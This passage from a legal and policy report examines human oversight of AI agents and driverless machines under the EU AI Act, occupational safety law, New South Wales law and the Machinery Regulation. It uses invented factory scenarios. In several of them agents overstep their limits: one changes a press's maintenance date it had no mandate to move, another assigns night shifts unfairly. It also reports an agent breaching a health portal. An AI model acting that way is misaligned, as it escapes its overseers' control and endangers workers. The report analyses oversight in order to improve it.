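Article 14 does not specify how many errors a supervisor has to catch. The five abilities concern what people can do, and for automation bias, the system only has to enable them to stay aware of it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, for example, seem to have had the power to override the system, though they rarely used it when it mattered.

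An authority could also read the article more strictly. Its first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and its second requires that oversight aim to minimise risk. The authority could argue that supervision which misses nearly everything is not effective, whatever controls it includes, and that a prompt showing one line of code does not enable anyone to interpret what the system is about to do.

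The stricter reading fits the article's purpose better, but it would be hard to enforce without a threshold. Catching 60 per cent of errors might be good for a supervisor reviewing ambiguous job applications but poor for one checking for orders above a fixed limit. Because the duties don't apply before December 2027, no authority has yet had to decide what level of oversight counts as effective.

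### What Article 26 requires of the employer

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, who include most employers with high-risk systems. An employer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions for the shift agent require a person to check any roster with fewer than eight hours between two shifts, the factory has to arrange that check, even if its head of maintenance has not read them.

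The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The planner needs to know enough about shift work to recognise a bad roster. She would lack authority if she needed permission to change one, particularly from a manager whose targets depended on that roster.

The requirement for "support" may help an overworked supervisor most. The Act does not limit how many requests one person may handle. But if each hour's requests take two hours to review, as they did for the planner with 12 agents, her employer does not seem to have given her the necessary support. Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their staff and resources, so the factory could hire a second planner, use fewer agents or have them send fewer requests.

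If the employer controls the system's input data, it has to make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Two years of work records could fail this test if one of the fastest mechanics spent half that time on parental leave and the agent counted those months as zero repairs.

### Monitoring and incidents

Employers must monitor a high-risk system in line with its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

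Employers have to report serious incidents faster. They have to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, serious incidents include a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the system caused it indirectly. If the shift agent gave a mechanic three double shifts in a row and he lost a hand in a press, the factory might have to report it. It might also have to report a roster that consistently disadvantaged women, even if nobody was hurt.

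The reporting duty begins when the employer identifies the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had breached the Australian health portal, and an employer that doesn't look for incidents may never discover one. That employer could still have broken its duty to monitor, but an authority would have to find out that something had gone wrong before it could act.

The system's logs may be the best evidence. Employers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. If the shift agent runs on the seller's servers, the factory may have no logs to keep, so it should agree on access to them in the contract.

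### Informing workers

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the workers' representatives and the affected workers. If the system makes or assists decisions about individuals, the employer must also tell those individuals, including job applicants.

Article 26 gives workers a right to information but no right to refuse the system. The Act also lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and it allows collective agreements that do the same. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts certain decisions made without human involvement.

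### The AI literacy duty

Article 4, on AI literacy, does apply to the factory's ordinary purchasing agent, because it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems. It is already in force. Since the Omnibus replaced its wording, they have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The measures should take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the context, and the people on whom the company will use the system.

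The new text adds that companies need not guarantee any specific level of literacy. A short course on what the agent's prompts mean and what the agent may order would probably count as a measure, even if the planner remembered little of it. This literacy duty is weaker than the one for high-risk systems, whose supervisors must have the necessary competence. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4.

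### Dates and fines

The main duties for Annex III systems, including the shift agent, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 26* gives the same dates for the employer's duties.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the EU market before 2 December 2027 come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a shift-scheduling system in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act's oversight duties, as long as the system doesn't change much. But AI products change often, and a new model or purpose might end the exemption.

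Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a web guide to the employment rules, puts the maximum penalty at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus extended the special caps for small companies to somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees. These maximums show little about what an employer would be fined for an inattentive supervisor.

### Guidelines and standards

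The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classification. It released a draft in May and took comments until July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point. They cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans other guidelines on how to meet the requirements, which would be the natural place to explain effective oversight.

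European standards could give companies more certainty. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes it meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, but they missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for the Omnibus. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management for providers. The others were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard to follow for human oversight.

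### Whether people can oversee agents they cannot follow

The shift agent might take hundreds of small steps to produce one roster. People disagree about whether anyone can oversee such a system effectively without following each step.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think the usual methods reach their limits here. They describe a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent saves her little time if she approves every reply, but if she instead reads a summary at the end of the week, she may learn of a problem only after it has done harm. For example, the agent might decline each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar, but mostly turn away her students because they ask at short notice. She cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any single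 refusal.

The shift agent could do something similar. It might have a good reason each time it gives a certain mechanic the night shift, since he lives nearby, knows the old press and never asks to swap. But by the end of the month, he has worked 14 of 20 nights.

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person shapes the agent's behaviour before it acts. She writes down the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it where no rule applies, and when it must return a decision to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the document. For the shift agent, she might write that it should cover breakdowns, publish rosters a week ahead and share nights fairly. It would also have to stop and ask her before giving anyone a seventh night in a month, because no single roster shows that pattern.

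The idea resembles how managers delegate. They set goals and limits, leave the work to someone else and judge the results. But an employee learns many unwritten expectations from training and conversation, and Baum and colleagues argue that employers can't rely on an agent to do so. An employer therefore has to spell out more of those expectations.

Baum and colleagues accept that a document setting limits on an agent achieves little unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it. They want developers to train agents to respect such limits, and they want technical barriers inside and outside the agent. The barriers probably deserve more trust than the training, because in Ying and colleagues' simulations they held even when agents had lost their instructions.

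### Do advance limits satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal fits Article 14, and parts of the text support them. The article allows measures that the provider builds in beforehand, and it links oversight to the system's level of autonomy. It requires that supervisors be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies, which they can do without reading every step.

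Other parts require more than advance limits. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, override its output "in any particular situation" and stop it. A rule written in advance cannot do this for the planner when the agent meets a case she hadn't thought of. The most natural reading seems to be that advance limits can count as part of oversight if someone can still step in. Baum and colleagues don't claim more than this, since they present their proposal as an addition to monitoring and intervention.

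Being able to reverse an output also helps little once an exhausted mechanic has worked the night shift, so the rule for handing such decisions back to a person has to apply before the shift starts.

A person who sees only the cases an agent hands back may not understand the agent well enough to oversee it. If the planner forgot to limit consecutive shifts, the agent would have no instruction to refer them to her. Anticipatory oversight relies less on noticing errors and more on foreseeing them, which is also difficult. Baum and colleagues expect gaps and rely on later inspection to find them, but this would involve reading logs, which people often do badly.

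Their paper is a philosophical argument, not an experiment. They also cite a consensus paper from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, which describes such guardrails as a research frontier. The closest evidence so far, Yan's experiment, is discouraging. People who wrote rules in advance were less well protected than those who decided on each action, mainly because most of their rules only told the assistant to ask. A planner who knows the work and has a month of rosters in front of her might write better rules.

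## What occupational safety law requires

The AI Act's human oversight duties do not cover the factory's purchasing agent, but occupational safety law has applied since the agent was first used. That law makes the employer responsible for any risk the work creates, without sorting systems into classes. The risk may come from a chemical, a ladder or an agent that postpones servicing a press.

The factory therefore has to start by asking what could injure the people who work at the press. A ten-line script that can move service dates raises serious safety questions, while a very capable agent that only orders printer paper raises almost none.

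### The employer's general duty

The main EU law on safety at work is *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), usually called the Framework Directive. It is addressed to member states, so the factory must follow the national law that implements it, which may be stricter.

Employers must ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Workers must also take care of themselves and others as far as possible, in line with their training and instructions, and report serious and immediate dangers, but these duties do not affect the employer's responsibility. If the planner overlooks the postponed service, the factory is still responsible for the safety of the people at the press. That gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, at least in law.

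Member states may limit the employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, or for exceptional events whose consequences could not have been avoided even with all due care. The factory would struggle to use this exception because the factory itself gave the agent write access to the maintenance calendar.

### The principles of prevention

Article 6 of the Framework Directive lists nine principles that employers must follow when they choose protective measures. The table gives them in order, with invented examples from the factory.

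| Principle | What it could mean at the factory |
|---|---|
| Avoid risks | Keep the agent out of the live maintenance calendar |
| Evaluate the risks that cannot be avoided | Work out what could happen if the press misses a service for some other reason |
| Combat risks at source | Keep spare seals in stock, so that a late delivery doesn't delay the service |
| Adapt the work to the individual, especially to reduce monotony and a fixed pace | Limit how many requests the planner has to answer in an hour |
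| Adapt to technical progress | Adopt a better automated check when one becomes available |
| Replace the dangerous with something less dangerous | Use an agent that can suggest dates in place of one that can change them |
| Develop a coherent overall prevention policy | Have maintenance, purchasing and IT agree on the agent's access |
| Put collective protection before individual protection | Fit a lock that stops an overdue press for everyone, before asking each operator to check the date |
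| Give workers appropriate instructions | Tell the planner which date changes are dangerous |

The Framework Directive's list of principles begins with avoiding risks and ends with instructions, but the Directive does not state that each principle outranks the next. Only the eighth expressly puts one kind of measure before another. Safety professionals commonly use a stricter ranking, the hierarchy of controls. They first try to remove the hazard, then to replace it with something safer, then to put a barrier between it and people. Rules, training and supervision come next, and personal protective equipment comes last.

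Having a person approve an agent's actions belongs with rules and supervision, near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, because it works only while that person is paying attention. A guard on a press protects the operator's hand even when the operator is distracted. Simulations by Ying and colleagues suggest that removing the agent's write access also protects without relying on anyone's attention.

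Supervision is still useful because a barrier protects only against dangers that someone foresaw, while an attentive planner may notice others. But an employer that relies on the planner to guard against a danger it already knows about should be able to explain why it could not remove or block that danger.

This may become harder to explain as automated checks improve. Australian employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and Mondaq's *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?*, a legal commentary, argues that this standard will rise as AI-based safety controls become more common. After a serious incident with a shuttle car at a coal mine, the Queensland regulator called on site managers to evaluate extra controls, particularly AI or infrared cameras. The EU principle of adapting to technical progress could have a similar effect. Anthropic's automated check already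 caught far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did, though these were computer commands and put no worker in danger.

### Risk assessment

Employers must assess the risks to their workers, including risks from the choice of work equipment, and have that assessment available. Member states decide what documents companies of different sizes must keep.

An assessment also goes out of date. Employers must be alert to the need to adjust their measures as circumstances change, and a new model or default setting can be such a change. Safe Work Australia, which develops Australia's model safety laws, warns in its guidance on AI that changing an existing AI system may introduce new risks or alter old ones, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*, a trade news report from July 2026.

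Employers must also consider a worker's capabilities as regards health and safety when assigning a task, and this duty applies to the choice of supervisor. A planner who has never seen a press serviced might not know which requests to postpone maintenance are dangerous, however carefully she reads them.

### Consultation and training

Employers must consult workers or their representatives when they plan and introduce new technology, about how the choice of equipment, the working conditions and the working environment will affect safety and health. Employers must also involve representatives with specific responsibility for safety, or consult them in advance and in good time, on any measure that may substantially affect safety. These representatives can propose their own measures, and workers can appeal to the safety authority if they think the employer's measures are inadequate.

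This gives workers more influence than the AI Act does, since Article 26 only entitles them to information. They still have no veto. At the factory, the duty would be easy to miss because the agent arrived as purchasing software, and the head of maintenance may not have thought of it as a safety matter. The press operators could have told her that they rely on the service date.

Workers must also receive safety training when they start or change jobs, and when their employer introduces new equipment or technology. The training must reflect new risks, be repeated periodically if necessary, and take place during working hours at no cost to workers. A factory that adds 12 agents to the planner's job must therefore teach her about their dangers during her working hours.

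### Duties for work equipment

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), known as the Work Equipment Directive, also covers the press because it applies to "any machine, apparatus, tool or installation used at work". The text does not mention software, so it is unclear whether the purchasing agent is work equipment too, but the factory's duties for the press are the same either way.

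The employer must choose equipment that suits the work and maintain it so that it stays safe for its whole working life. If a machine can deteriorate in a way that creates danger, competent persons must inspect it periodically and after exceptional events that could make it unsafe, such as an accident, a modification or a long period out of use. The employer must record the results and keep any maintenance log up to date.

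A two-week delay does not automatically break these rules. The directive sets no service intervals, and member states determine the conditions for inspections. If the press was in good condition and a competent fitter agreed to the delay, its maintenance might still have been adequate. But the agent moved the date because a seal had not arrived, which is not evidence of the press's condition. If the postponed service included an inspection required by national law, the factory may also have missed a legal deadline without anyone there knowing.

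If equipment involves a specific risk, employers must restrict its repair and maintenance to designated workers with specific training. A software agent can't be one of these workers. Whether changing a service date counts as maintenance is debatable, but letting an agent decide when maintenance happens fits badly with a rule that reserves the work for trained people.

### A risk assessment for the postponed service

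Suppose the press is hydraulic and a fitter replaces the seals that hold the pressure at each service. If a seal wears out, the ram, the heavy moving part, could sink while someone's hand is underneath. After discovering the postponed service, the head of maintenance considers letting the agent change dates only with the planner's approval. A short risk assessment might look like this.

| Question | Assessment |
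|---|---|
| What is the hazard? | The press runs past its service date with worn seals, and the ram sinks unexpectedly |
| Who is exposed? | Press operators on all shifts, fitters and the night cleaner |
| What protects them now? | A written rule that the agent may not change service dates, and a planner who reads its log afterwards |
| Would approval by the planner be enough? | No. She answers hundreds of requests, is tired by the afternoon, and sees a new date but not the state of the seals |
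| What would protect them better? | The agent works from a daily copy of the calendar and has no access to the original. A lock prevents an overdue press from starting until a fitter has inspected it |
| What risk remains? | A fitter under pressure could release the press too early, and a seal could fail before the service date |
| When must the factory review this? | After any incident, and whenever the agent's model, settings or tasks change |

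Approval looks like an improvement, because the planner could stop a change before it took effect. Suppose the agent requested two dangerous postponements a month, or 24 a year. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. If the planner did as well, about ten dangerous postponements a year would go ahead. If she caught only 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about 21 would. Neither rate comes from a factory, so these totals are only a rough guide to how many could get through.

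She also has reasons to approve. Refusing means taking the press out of production and explaining why, and most short delays do no harm.

If the agent has only a copy of the calendar, it can't postpone a service, even if the planner isn't paying attention. The calendar software has no read-only option, so the IT administrator would have to export the copy each night, but that is a small job. The agent could still suggest a date, and someone who had inspected the press would decide.

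The lock also covers cases that don't involve the agent, such as a manager postponing a service to finish a large order. If the agent fails to order a seal, the press stays idle, which costs the factory money but doesn't injure the operators. The lock needs careful design, because people tend to bypass a device that often stops production for no good reason. Keeping spare seals in stock would make such stops rarer.

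### The United States

US federal law has no workplace safety rule specific to AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that enforces workplace safety law, would have to rely on its existing rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. That clause requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.

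To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA has to show that:

- the hazard existed in the workplace
- the employer or its industry recognised it
- it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm
- the employer had a feasible way to remove or reduce it

The press would probably meet these conditions if its seals were badly worn. Industry has long known that poorly maintained presses injure people, and OSHA would not have to show that anyone recognised AI as a hazard. The factory could also have prevented the postponement cheaply by removing the agent's access.

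The clause fits other effects of AI less well. A planner who became ill from stress would struggle to show a recognised hazard likely to cause serious physical harm. The clause also places no general duty on employers to write a risk assessment or consult workers about new technology, so an American factory could introduce the same agent without having to consult the press operators.

### New South Wales

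New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, chose to name the technology in its safety law. Its parliament passed the Digital Work Systems Act, which amends that law, on 12 February 2026, and the Act received assent six days later, according to the record of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025).

According to the state regulator's summary, SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a digital work system is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also included "software". According to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, parliament removed the word because of concerns that it might cover ordinary tools such as email. The removal may make little difference, since nearly all software runs on algorithms.

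Under the new section 19(3)(c1) in New South Wales, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. This would cover the postponed service. The duty protects more people than the EU's Framework Directive, which defines a worker as someone an employer employs, because a business also owes it to workers whose activities the business influences or directs.

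Section 21A covers systems that allocate work. The business must consider whether this allocation creates any of four risks, which NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) lists as:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
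- unlawful discriminatory practices or decisions

The upper house amended the bill after the lower house passed that version, but Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*, a commentary on the finished Act, lists the same four risks. According to the bulletin, inspectors will probably ask whether an organisation has assessed a system's effects on stress and fatigue, introduced controls, and checked that those controls work. An organisation may use a consultant or the software supplier for this, but it needs evidence that it considered the issues itself. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Workplace Safety* adds that employers can't avoid liability by attributing a decision to an automated system or its supplier.

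When the Act received assent, only the provisions related to preparing guidelines on inspections by union officials with entry permits took effect. These officials can already inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach of safety law. The Act will let them require reasonable assistance from the business if they give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.

According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* (June 2026), the remaining provisions would start on a date the government had yet to announce, at least one month after the guidelines were published. LegalVision's *WHS And OHS Regulatory Update* (July 2026) reports that union officials already have expanded powers. This is hard to reconcile with the regulator's timetable, because the draft guidelines still needed four to six weeks of public consultation. Employers in the state should check for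 a start date before relying on either account. Waiting for that date would gain them little, since the regulator says the section 19 amendment clarifies that the existing duty covers digital work systems.

### The Australian review

Other Australian states could follow. Safe Work Australia published its review of the country's model safety laws on 19 October 2026. *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, lists 21 recommendations from the review, including a national strategy on AI and digital technology. Under this strategy, Safe Work Australia would monitor how safety laws apply to these technologies and introduce new regulations, codes of practice or amendments where it found gaps.

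The strategy would address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). The law firm Holding Redlich's *Five Key Recommendations For Work Health And Safety Laws* (2026) describes the plan more cautiously, as monitoring AI for opportunities to regulate. The review did not recommend that every state copy the New South Wales Act now. Its recommendations become law only if ministers agree and each state or territory then changes its own legislation. Victoria still has not adopted the model work health and safety laws.

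Another of the review's recommendations could matter more to people who supervise AI. It would apply the hierarchy of controls to psychosocial risks (risks to mental health from how work is organised), as some Australian jurisdictions already do. An employer whose planner was overwhelmed by requests would then have to try reducing them before offering her a course on coping with stress.

### The health of supervisors

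Supervising agents can be a risk to the supervisor's health. The planner with 12 agents gets more requests than she can read. The agents set the pace, the requests look alike, and a mistake could injure someone. Her work is close to the monotonous work at a predetermined rate that the Framework Directive tells employers to reduce. The EU directive on work with display screens, 90/270/EEC, also requires employers to assess the risk of mental stress.

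Unclear responsibility may add to the strain. If the planner, the head of maintenance and the software company each believe that someone else checks the agent's date changes, the planner may learn only after an accident that the job was hers. According to Mondaq's commentary on rising safety standards, Safe Work Australia sees a need for clearer definitions of safety roles, particularly where AI may contribute to an unintended breach. The commentary also raises the question of how managers can verify a system that traditional methods may not be able to audit.

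Section 21A in New South Wales could help supervisors in this position. Lawmakers seem to have had in mind systems that assign deliveries or shifts, but agents that keep sending the planner requests also give her work. If the section covers such requests, her employer would have to consider whether the workload was excessive. If the section is not yet in force, no court can have tested this reading.

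The evidence that supervising agents harms people's health is still mostly indirect. Low control over one's work and excessive monitoring are well-recognised risks, but they are usually discussed as problems for people whom AI tracks or manages, whose position differs from a supervisor's. The experiments with permission prompts measured what people caught, and Anthropic's figures measured how much its staff had to read, but neither measured health effects. Some supervisors may also find the work less tiring than the tasks the agents took over.

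Employers can act without settling this question, because their duty is to assess the risk in their own workplace. The factory can count the planner's requests per hour, record how often alerts reach her outside working hours, and ask her how she copes. If the load is too high, the order of preventive measures also applies to her. Running agents in a sandbox might remove most of the requests, and a second planner could share the rest. Telling her to take more breaks would help little if the requests kept arriving at the same rate.

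### Overlap and gaps with the AI Act

An employer that follows the AI Act may still be breaking safety law. *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, a paper from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), stresses that the Act complements existing EU and national law, so complying with it alone does not guarantee that using AI at work is lawful. The factory examples fall under different combinations of the Act and these other laws.

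| What happens | AI Act's high-risk duties | EU safety law |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent postpones the press's service | Do not apply | Applies now |
| The shift agent gives a mechanic three double shifts in a row | Apply from December 2027 | Applies now |
| A ranking system in effect rejects 280 applicants whose files nobody opened | Apply from December 2027 | Does not apply, because applicants are not yet workers |
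| The purchasing agent places 30 unnecessary orders | Do not apply | Does not apply unless the orders endanger workers |

The logs that the AI Act requires the factory to keep for the shift agent would show how often people worked at night, which the factory also needs to know for its assessment under safety law. Safety law already requires the factory to deal with the risk of exhaustion, but it doesn't require the agent's seller to design the system for human oversight, and the AI Act won't until December 2027.

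That gap remains for the purchasing agent even after 2027. The factory must assess the risk the agent creates, but the seller of an ordinary agent has no duty under Article 14 to provide a usable log, a stop button or a way to reverse its actions. The factory can ask in the contract for information about how the agent behaves, though a small customer may not get it. Even without that information, the factory must protect the people at the press. It can do so by keeping the agent out of the calendar, which doesn't require knowing how the model works.

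## Supervising autonomous machines

A driverless pallet truck has to work in the same warehouse as people, so the factory can't shut it out the way it can block its purchasing agent from the maintenance calendar. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, governs the design of such trucks. It replaces a 2006 directive written on the assumption that every mobile machine had a driver or operator.

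The Machinery Regulation's design rules bind manufacturers and apply to machines when they are first sold or put into service. The factory therefore doesn't have to rebuild a truck it bought in 2025, but if it builds a truck for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer.

### Three definitions

Annex III contains the design requirements, and its section 3.1.1 defines the terms for driverless machines. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions work, within its travel and working area, "without permanent interaction of an operator". A truck that needs someone to watch for pedestrians is not autonomous in this sense, even if it steers itself.

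Under the Machinery Regulation, a supervisor is the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it excludes a planner who approves an agent's orders and someone who watches a robot arm bolted to the floor.

The supervisory function is "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device on which the supervisor receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. In a warehouse, the device could be a screen in the dispatch office that shows where each truck is, with a few buttons.

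### What the supervisor sees and may order

Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant", but does not define when one is relevant. Any such function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to current or imminent situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention, so a log read afterwards would not be enough.

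The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. She can't raise its speed, switch off its scanner or send it down a closed aisle. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires a stop that ends in a safe state, but it lets supervisors override a system's output in other ways.

Even these orders must be available only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. A camera view would presumably count as indirect.

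Read literally, this condition also applies to stopping. If the camera in an aisle failed, the supervisor could not stop the truck there, just when she might most want to. This is surely not the intended effect. The harm is limited because Annex III also requires protective devices to stay fully effective or trigger a stop by themselves.

Finally, the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. This rule concerns the equipment rather than the supervisor's attention, so if she leaves the screen on while she fetches a coffee, the function is arguably still active and the trucks can keep moving. The definition supports this reading because it describes the surveillance as non-permanent, but it leaves open how long she may be away.

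The official guide to the Machinery Regulation might answer such questions. According to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the revised guide should be ready by 20 January 2027. It will offer examples and best practices, but not binding interpretations. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) shows that drafting was still under way in April and that progress was slow on substantial changes to existing machines, one of the harder topics.

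### Protection that does not depend on the supervisor

Under section 3.3, the control system of an autonomous machine must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor has ordered an action. For example, if the supervisor presses start while someone is standing in front of an autonomous truck, the truck must not drive into them.

Under Section 3.3.3, manufacturers must protect people nearby in one or both of two ways, depending on the risk assessment. The machine can work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. An enclosed zone suits an automated storage area that nobody enters during operation. In an ordinary warehouse, the trucks need to detect the people picking goods from the same shelves.

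The supervisor can't provide this protection. Suppose she oversees six trucks that travel at 1.5 metres a second and slow by 1 metre per second every second when they brake. Someone steps out three metres ahead of one of them. If she looks at each truck's picture for five seconds in turn, she is looking at the right one only a sixth of the time. Even when she is, if she takes 1.5 seconds to react and press stop, the truck travels 2.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 1.1 metres while braking. It needs about 3.4 metres to stop, so it hits the person. A scanner that triggers the brakes within half a second stops the truck in about 1.9 metres.

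The main difference from supervising a software agent is that a truck must be safe while nobody is watching. The Machinery Regulation requires this because a truck can't wait for approval at every corner. An order can wait, so the planner can be given the role, at least on paper, of checking it before the agent places it, and her attention may be the only thing that prevents a mistake. The truck's supervisor deals with the remaining problems, such as a truck that has stopped because a pallet is blocking the aisle.

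Annex III also applies this idea to the operator's work, requiring manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. The principles they must consider include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The planner with 12 agents faces both conditions, and if the Machinery Regulation covered her agents, their manufacturer would have had to consider her workload when designing them.

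### When the connection drops

Suppose a wireless access point fails while two of the six trucks are in the east aisle. The manufacturer has set the trucks to stop if they lose contact with the supervisor's screen for two seconds.

| Moment | What the trucks do | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | They keep moving, and their scanners and brakes still work | Nothing remotely. Her screen shows that two trucks have lost contact |
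| Two seconds later | They brake and stand still without dropping their loads | Send a colleague to the aisle |
| The connection returns | They stay where they are | Look at the camera picture of each truck and the area around it |
| She orders a start | Each truck moves only if its own sensors find the way clear | Stop it again |

At 1.5 metres a second, each truck covers three metres before it starts to brake. That is acceptable only because its scanner works without the network. If the truck relied on a server to recognise people in its camera pictures, it couldn't detect them over those three metres. Section 1.2.6 rules out such a design because a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.

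The two-second limit is invented. The Machinery Regulation specifies no time for autonomous machines. Under a separate rule, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. For autonomous machines, the requirement to stop seems to follow from section 3.2.4, because a supervisory function that can neither send information nor receive orders is hard to call active.

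The moment when the connection returns is also dangerous. By then the colleague may be kneeling behind a truck to see what is wrong, so the truck must not start unexpectedly. Annex III allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this creates no hazard. With people in the aisle, it is safer for the supervisor to look at each truck first, even if this takes a few minutes.

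Stopping isn't always the safest response, because a truck might halt in front of a fire exit. Driving on to the next bay would be better, but the truck would then be operating while the supervisory function was inactive. The factory can avoid the problem by planning routes where a stopped truck wouldn't block an exit and by checking the wireless signal along them. If the network fails every hour, the factory can expect complaints, and someone may suggest extending the limit from two seconds to 20, which would let a truck travel 30 metres out of contact. Annex III requires manufacturers to prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation.

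### Machines that learn

Section 1.2.1 has extra rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", which are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. A truck that learns faster routes from experience could be an example.

Such a control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, which comes close to a legal ban on the autonomy gap. A truck that learned to take a short cut through an aisle that the manufacturer's instructions reserve for pedestrians would break this rule, even if it never touched anyone. The instructions must also describe the intended travel and working areas and the danger zones, so an employer can check where the limits are.

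The ban covers only the limits the manufacturer has defined. Suppose the factory closes aisle 4 to trucks at two o'clock, when the shifts change and the aisle is full of people. If the map in the truck's software allows aisle 4 all day, the truck can drive there at two without exceeding the manufacturer's limits, even though the factory has not authorised it. The factory would have to enter its own rule in the software, if the software has a setting for it.

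The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The truck may therefore learn a better route, but it may not learn that it can brake later because people usually step aside. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

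For these learning machines, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that this data remains available for one year. A separate rule on control systems in general requires a five-year log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. If a truck hits someone after an update, an authority can use the log to find out which version it was running.

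Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine meets the requirements, if the authority makes a reasoned request. The injured worker and the factory have no right to them under these rules. A factory that wants to investigate its own near misses needs a separate log, and should ask for one before buying the trucks.

### What machines can do in practice

The Machinery Regulation sets requirements for how autonomous machines must work, but existing machines may not meet them. Jean-Christophe Blaise, who heads an equipment safety laboratory at the French research institute INRS, writes in KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025) that some machines are sold as compliant before their makers have fully developed them. Safety scanners can't cover every situation a moving machine may meet, such as a load falling on someone or the machine trapping a person against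 a wall. The ground, light, temperature and humidity also vary.

Blaise concludes that the safety of driverless machines still depends heavily on organisational measures, such as keeping the working area largely clear, putting up signs and training people. This weakens the contrast with software agents. The supervisor doesn't have to catch every error, but the factory still has to keep people and trucks apart where the sensors are weak, as part of its risk assessment under occupational safety law.

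Enclosing the danger zone is harder outdoors. KAN (2025), a German body that promotes workers' safety in technical standards, points out that the danger zones of driverless farm machines are generally open to the public. Walkers can therefore enter them without the safety training that a farmer can give staff.

### Accidents and accident data

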